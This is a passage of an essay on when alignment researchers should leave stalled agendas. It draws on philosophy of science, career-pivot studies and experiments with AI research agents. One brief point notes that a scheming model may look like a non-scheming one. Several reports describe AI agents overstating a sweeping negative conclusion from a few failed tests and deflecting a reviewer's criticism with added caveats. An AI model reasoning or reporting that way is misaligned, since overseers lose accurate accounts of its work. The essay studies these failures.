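Garriga-Alonso also disputes what some of the negative results mean. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that the usual procedure, in which an AI system describes a sparse autoencoder's features, seemed to work just as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one. This looks very bad for sparse autoencoders, because a random network has learned no concepts. Garriga-Alonso thinks it mainly shows that the automatic descriptions are still poor, and he expects them to improve as AI systems do.

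He admits that sparse autoencoders had not helped him at all in his own research, because he worked on small networks that he could analyse by hand. He was therefore not defending years of his own work on them, but his optimism also rests on what the tool might become. He suggests letting an autoencoder use information from earlier words, or training it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and he hopes for a better theory of how models represent concepts. These are reasonable things to try. But no number of failures could disprove the hope that the right theory will make everything work, so it should carry little weight until someone says which result would count against it.

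In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for trying to fully understand neural networks, even when easier methods produce useful results sooner. His first reason is that a scheming model may behave exactly like one that isn't scheming, so researchers may have to look inside to tell them apart. His second is that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will still work on a very different future system.

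Gao then cites progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce the behaviour. The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand while the earlier researchers used an existing one. He guesses that the method can be extended to existing models.

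He also thinks that the field can measure its progress. One test is to remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the model still performs the task. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, which shows how far the field has to go, so researchers track progress by trying to improve their scores on weaker ones. But scores can rise without the research getting closer to anything useful, which is what Google DeepMind thought had happened with its own measure of sparse autoencoders.

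One critic replied to Gao that full understanding is probably impossible, since an AI system contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question about the system with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The critic saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, yet still wanted most of these agendas to continue as part of a mixed portfolio. Another reader suggested that "promising" should mean an agenda could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Research that meets this standard may look very limited now, and it would be hard to show that an agenda fails the standard until most of the ten years have passed.

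### When holding out is rational

Philosophers of science argued about stalled agendas long before anyone worked on AI alignment. Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, described science as a competition between research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a belt of secondary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive while the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating when the adjustments only explain away results that others already found.

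Lakatos thought it could be rational for scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it. One of his examples was William Prout's proposal of 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was repeatedly measured at about 35.5, and the programme looked bad for most of a century. Then scientists discovered isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. The figure of 35.5 is an average, because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37.

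Lakatos thought scientists could take the risk of staying with a programme, but only if they were honest about its poor record. He also thought that journals should generally refuse their papers and that foundations should refuse them money.

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend objected that this advice rules nothing out. If a degenerating programme may recover at any time, a scientist who stays with it is never wrong to do so, and the standard has no force without a time limit. Against any such limit, Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had raised the same objection to abandoning theories too quickly.

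The forward-looking test partly avoids this objection because it needs no fixed limit, so a researcher who applies it may leave after two years or after twenty. But she has to estimate both agendas' chances of success, and Lakatos and Feyerabend offered no way to do that. If she does not trust her estimates, a review date set in advance, like Google DeepMind's two weeks, is a crude but useful substitute.

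Lakatos mainly asked whether a scientist may hold out. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how holding out could help everybody else. The scientists in his model are like doctors choosing between two treatments without knowing which works better. Each doctor uses the treatment that currently seems better to her, then revises her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. A treatment produces evidence only while somebody uses it. If the better treatment does badly at first by chance and every doctor hears the results at once, they may all drop it, and then nobody will collect the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

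In Zollman's simulations, groups whose members shared results with only a few neighbours were slower to agree but more likely to settle on the better treatment, because bad luck in one place did not immediately put everyone off. Starting with strong opinions had a similar effect, because stubborn doctors kept using a treatment after some poor results. But when Zollman combined stubbornness with limited communication, the disagreement lasted so long that the group failed to settle on the better treatment. He concluded that a community needs diversity that lasts for a while and then ends.

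Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected bacteria, but a large study in 1954 found none in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers turned to stomach acid. The study had used a stain that did not show the bacteria well. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the early 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. The 1954 result was too narrow to justify abandoning the idea, and a few well-placed researchers who kept working on it might have saved decades.

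Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested the model under a wider range of conditions in 2017. They found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about because there are few researchers, little evidence in each round and two options of nearly equal quality. In easier cases, groups that shared everything were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner.

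Conceptual alignment research seems closer to the hard cases, since few people do it and clear results are rare. This is some reason to keep unpopular agendas alive. But the doctors in Zollman's model could count cures, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what success looks like. His slower groups also had as long as they needed, but if MIRI was right about the deadline, finding the best approach to alignment in thirty years would be too late.

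After MIRI gave up the 2017 programme, one of its staff made a case for exploration that took the deadline seriously. The staff member wrote that a good way to find a new direction would be for hundreds of people to try hundreds of angles, after which much of the field could move to whichever had produced results. The staff member thought the best angles to try were long shots that would help a great deal if they worked, and complained that nearly everyone working full-time on the problem was instead relying on optimistic assumptions, such as that the first powerful systems would be safe by default.

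The value of such a search depends heavily on how different the angles are. Suppose 100 people each try an approach with a 1% chance of success. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But suppose all 100 rely on a shared assumption that has a 30% chance of being true. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, because it has a one-in-thirty chance if the assumption holds and none otherwise, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 29%. This is why the commenter on MIRI's announcement wanted more people to develop their own angles, and worried about the growing push towards policy and established agendas.

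Variety is easy to overdo, though. A reader of Conjecture's post warned that researchers who aim directly for variety may produce wacky approaches and abandon careful thinking too early. Variety is only useful if the approaches have some chance of success.

The value of a researcher's exploration depends on who else is doing the work. The field loses little when she leaves an agenda that fifty other people are pursuing. But if she is the last one working on it, her departure may end the only test of an idea. She is also probably the person who can continue it with the least effort, since anyone else would have to learn it first. Being the last can therefore justify another year on an agenda she thinks will probably fail, provided she writes up what she tries, including what doesn't work.

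## Where the two sides part: bias, incentives and the cost of switching

Both sides can accept that only future results should count and still disagree about which mistake researchers usually make. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought many persist too long and few give up too soon. Defenders of slow conceptual work think people abandon the hard problems too early. Which mistake is more common depends on what pushes researchers to stay or leave, what they would lose by switching, and whether somebody less attached to the work would choose better.

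### Leaving hard problems without any bias

John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", his term for working on problems because they are easy, whether or not they matter most. The term comes from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's explanation starts with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been tampered with. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same amount of time on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. He produces some small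 but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

Neither Alice nor Bob needs a sunk cost bias to behave this way. Alice leaves because she applies the forward-looking test, and Bob stays because his work seems to be producing something. But suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people start on each kind of problem, and each year 60% of those remaining on the hard problem leave, compared with 10% on the easy one. After three years, about 6 people remain on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one.

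This is a reason to be careful with Google DeepMind's impression that few people quit too soon. A team leader can see colleagues struggling with bad projects, but when someone leaves a good problem after three months, nobody finds out what another year would have produced.

Wentworth thinks there is also a bias, which he calls "flinching away". His third newcomer, Carol, wonders whether she could solve Alice's problem without relying on accurate sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, turns back to something easier within seconds, and justifies it afterwards, perhaps by saying that the full problem is impossible or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. A bias like this makes people abandon a problem before they have put any work into it, so advice about sunk costs would not help them. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who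 he thinks can see places to start, and letting them form a mostly separate community.

Wentworth assumes in the post that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and acknowledges that many researchers would disagree. His selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. One reader objected that theoretical arguments against debate and eliciting latent knowledge don't rule out messy, partial solutions, so Alice may have stopped at the first obstacle. Another pointed out that many language researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern-matching, and that academics paid little attention to some of the papers that turned out to matter most. Bob's toy results might be an early stage of something similar.

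### Work that suits an employer

Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers helped the leading AI companies build more capable systems, partly through motivated reasoning about safety. They justified their work by the difference they expected it to make to the future. Nobody can observe that difference, so a researcher can usually think of a scenario in which the work her employer wants also helps.

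One of Ngo's examples is the "overhang" argument, which holds that faster progress now uses up the easy improvements and so makes later progress slower and less dangerous. He says people applied it to whichever input they wanted to speed up, including algorithms and investment, and assumed that something else would limit progress later. He includes himself in the criticism, saying that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing the essay, he discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

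A researcher under this kind of pressure may change topics several times, and so never look stuck, without reconsidering where she works. Staying for a salary or for good colleagues is not a sunk cost error, since both are future benefits. But she would be mistaken to believe that she was staying because the work was best for safety.

In a comment, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague described how resisting the incentives had hurt the group. In early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. It didn't publish these ideas and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding increased in 2026. The commenter argued that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. This is one group's account of itself, but it is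 a real example of the selection that Wentworth illustrates with invented people.

The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose output people struggle to check, wrote a reply. The researcher agreed that they would have made many of the same choices as the people Ngo criticised, and should change course if those choices had made things worse, but argued that Ngo had not shown this. For example, the researcher thought it was sensible to study simple human feedback before debate, because without a simple baseline nobody can tell whether the more complicated method adds anything.

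Ngo answered that a full accounting would require comparisons with alternative histories, which he doesn't think anyone can make reliably. He thought it more important to ask how far people had been rationalising. That is also hard to check, and he concedes that it is difficult to know what led any particular person to accept an argument. He can usefully report his own motives, but he has to infer other people's largely from how well their conclusions suited them, which is a reason to re-examine those conclusions but doesn't show that they are false.

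Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment for about a decade, warns of a slower trap in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. Newcomers have to take many things on trust, and may then go for years without questioning assumptions that determine what they work on, until they are "too stuck into a research life under those assumptions." By then a researcher's skills and collaborations may depend on the assumption she has begun to doubt. Her past effort is part of what keeps her there, but leaving would also have a real cost.

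He advises researchers to question their main assumptions early, to put five or ten times as much effort as they otherwise would into finding fatal flaws in alignment proposals, and to leave themselves lines of retreat. He would also rather people said openly that working on the hard problems requires too much sacrifice than took a loosely related job and convinced themselves that it addressed those problems. He says he is giving this advice without evidence.

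None of these three writers measured bias. A study could do so by giving the same research notes to the person who had spent four years on an agenda and to an equally skilled newcomer, then asking each to estimate the agenda's chance of success. If veterans were consistently more hopeful and later results did not support their optimism, attachment would be a likely explanation. If they were as pessimistic as the newcomers but stayed anyway, their incentives would deserve more attention. This test would miss people such as Carol, who leave before they have notes to share.

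### What a change of field costs

Even an unbiased researcher may be right to stay if she would lose too much by moving. The largest study of this loss is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed millions of papers and patents. For papers, they measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same scientist's recent work. Of the papers closest to the scientist's earlier work, 7.4% were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The penalty appeared across nearly all of science and had grown over five decades.

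Scientists may change direction because their old work is going badly, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the penalty for moving. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at outside shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew researchers from many fields to the same subject. They still found a penalty for those who had moved further.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that the largest kind of move makes sense only if a researcher expects a success in the new field to be worth more than three times as much as one in the old. Few decisions about a stalled alignment agenda fit that case. If the work has stalled, her chance of success if she stays may be far below 7.4%. She may also be moving to a nearby topic. An interpretability researcher who gives up sparse autoencoders for linear probes, for example, can keep much of her software and most of her mathematics.

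*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarises an independent evaluation of the working paper behind the study. The evaluator praised the paper's data and broad scope but thought it under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and raised alternative explanations such as the timing of rewards. Late rewards are a bigger drawback when the deadline is short.

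Part of the cost of switching seems to come from evaluators' doubts about outsiders rather than from lost expertise. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants who change disciplines face a penalty in doctoral admissions, before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone published in the new discipline appeared to reduce the penalty by about three quarters, though the letters may not have caused the whole difference. An alignment researcher might therefore lower her switching cost by working with someone in the new area before she moves. Students who switched and enrolled were also less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so evaluators' doubts probably do not explain the whole cost.

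Citations are a poor guide to the value of alignment work. They depend on how many other people work on a topic, so the last researcher on a neglected agenda will get few even if she is right. Bob's small results would probably be cited more than Alice's discovery that her problem was harder than it looked. MIRI's unpublished research could get almost no citations, and nobody would judge its policy campaign by them. Hill and colleagues also counted a hit in one field as equal to a hit in another, whereas an alignment researcher usually considers moving because she thinks the new problem matters more. Their study is a good reason to include retraining time in the comparison, as the invented researcher did when she allowed two years, but it doesn't show how many years she should allow.

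### Asking AI systems to decide

AI systems seem promising as less attached decision-makers, since they have no careers to protect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables differ from what a model expects. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

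The agents gave up individual ideas quickly. The one working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, often after small or badly designed tests. It then spent the remaining 110 hours, and a one-day extension, on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agents usually began with their most ambitious idea, so they were left with their weakest ones after rejecting the others hastily.

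But neither agent abandoned its project and started again. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have handed the question to a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Both runs also ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

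So the agents quit too early and persisted too long within the same project. Counting how often a researcher changes direction would not reveal this, because the agents made many small changes but avoided the large one.

The study's design may have caused some of the persistence. The agents had to produce a paper, so writing up a negative result was one of the few ways to finish. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the failure was a lack of creativity, short-sightedness or an inability to let go of an early belief. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, though it used up its money in just over two days. The team planned to test stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so these results describe the agents of mid-2026 and may not hold for later ones.

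Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, used Staw's investment case to test directly for escalation of commitment in o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When the model had chosen a division that then lost money, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million, or 23%. Staw's students had given theirs 65%. When the model inherited a failing choice from somebody else, it gave slightly more, $5.18 million.

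When the model advised the executive who had made the first choice, it never supported putting more money into a failing division in 500 trials. But it supported moving the money elsewhere in only 12.6% of cases where the division was failing, compared with 85.8% where it was doing well. Even without escalation, this advice is not much use, because it favours leaving a successful division far more often than a failing one.

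The results changed when two copies of the model discussed a failing investment. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. The gap is large, but the exact rates need checking because the averages reported for the two groups don't match the overall average. Barkett and colleagues also asked the model to play an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the executive also had stock options tied to the division and was facing a divorce and college fees, so protecting the division may have served his interests. This condition therefore doesn't isolate the effect of past investment.

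The single model cut funding readily, while the research agents never dropped a failing project. One likely reason is that in Staw's case the model is given the alternative and has to decide how to divide the money. A research agent has to notice that it should reconsider, and then come up with something better to do. Dalrymple at ARIA also needed someone else to raise the question of whether to reconsider.

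Both studies tested models rather than human researchers, so they are more useful as tests of particular ways to organise a decision than as evidence about how researchers behave. A model can reproduce patterns from human writing without having a reputation to defend, and it can fail for reasons that people don't share, such as losing track of its instructions over several days.

### Safeguards

Staw's experiment gives some support for bringing in people who did not start the project, though replications have been mixed. An outside reviewer also needs some power over the decision. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents could treat even the most serious criticism as a request for another caveat. Both papers were bad, so the test could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. If the 99.2% result holds beyond one model,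 adding a second member of the same team as an equal partner is a poor substitute for outside review.

Researchers can also set a stopping rule before they know how the work will go. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people committed less to a losing product when they had set minimum targets in advance. Judging people on how they made the decision, instead of on how it turned out, also reduced their commitment. It is harder to set targets for research than for sales, and Google DeepMind offered no data on whether its own time limits work.

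Kirgis and colleagues tried the opposite kind of rule, meant to stop agents from settling on an idea too soon. The agents were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless another AI agent judged that they had explored enough. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A human team with a similar exception should probably let someone outside the project decide when to use it.

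An automatic exit would be too blunt for slow conceptual work. The rule could instead trigger a review that requires the researcher to compare her agenda with a named alternative. The options should include "stop now", which takes no effort to add and might have helped Dalrymple sooner.

Ngo proposes that individuals state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on and, if one of those beliefs turns out to be false, either admit it or explain why their decision no longer depends on it. He prefers individual statements because groups make it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility. He offers no test of the idea, and it could backfire, since a researcher who has defended a belief in public has one more reason to protect it. A private note left with a colleague, to be opened on a set date, would avoid some of that pressure.
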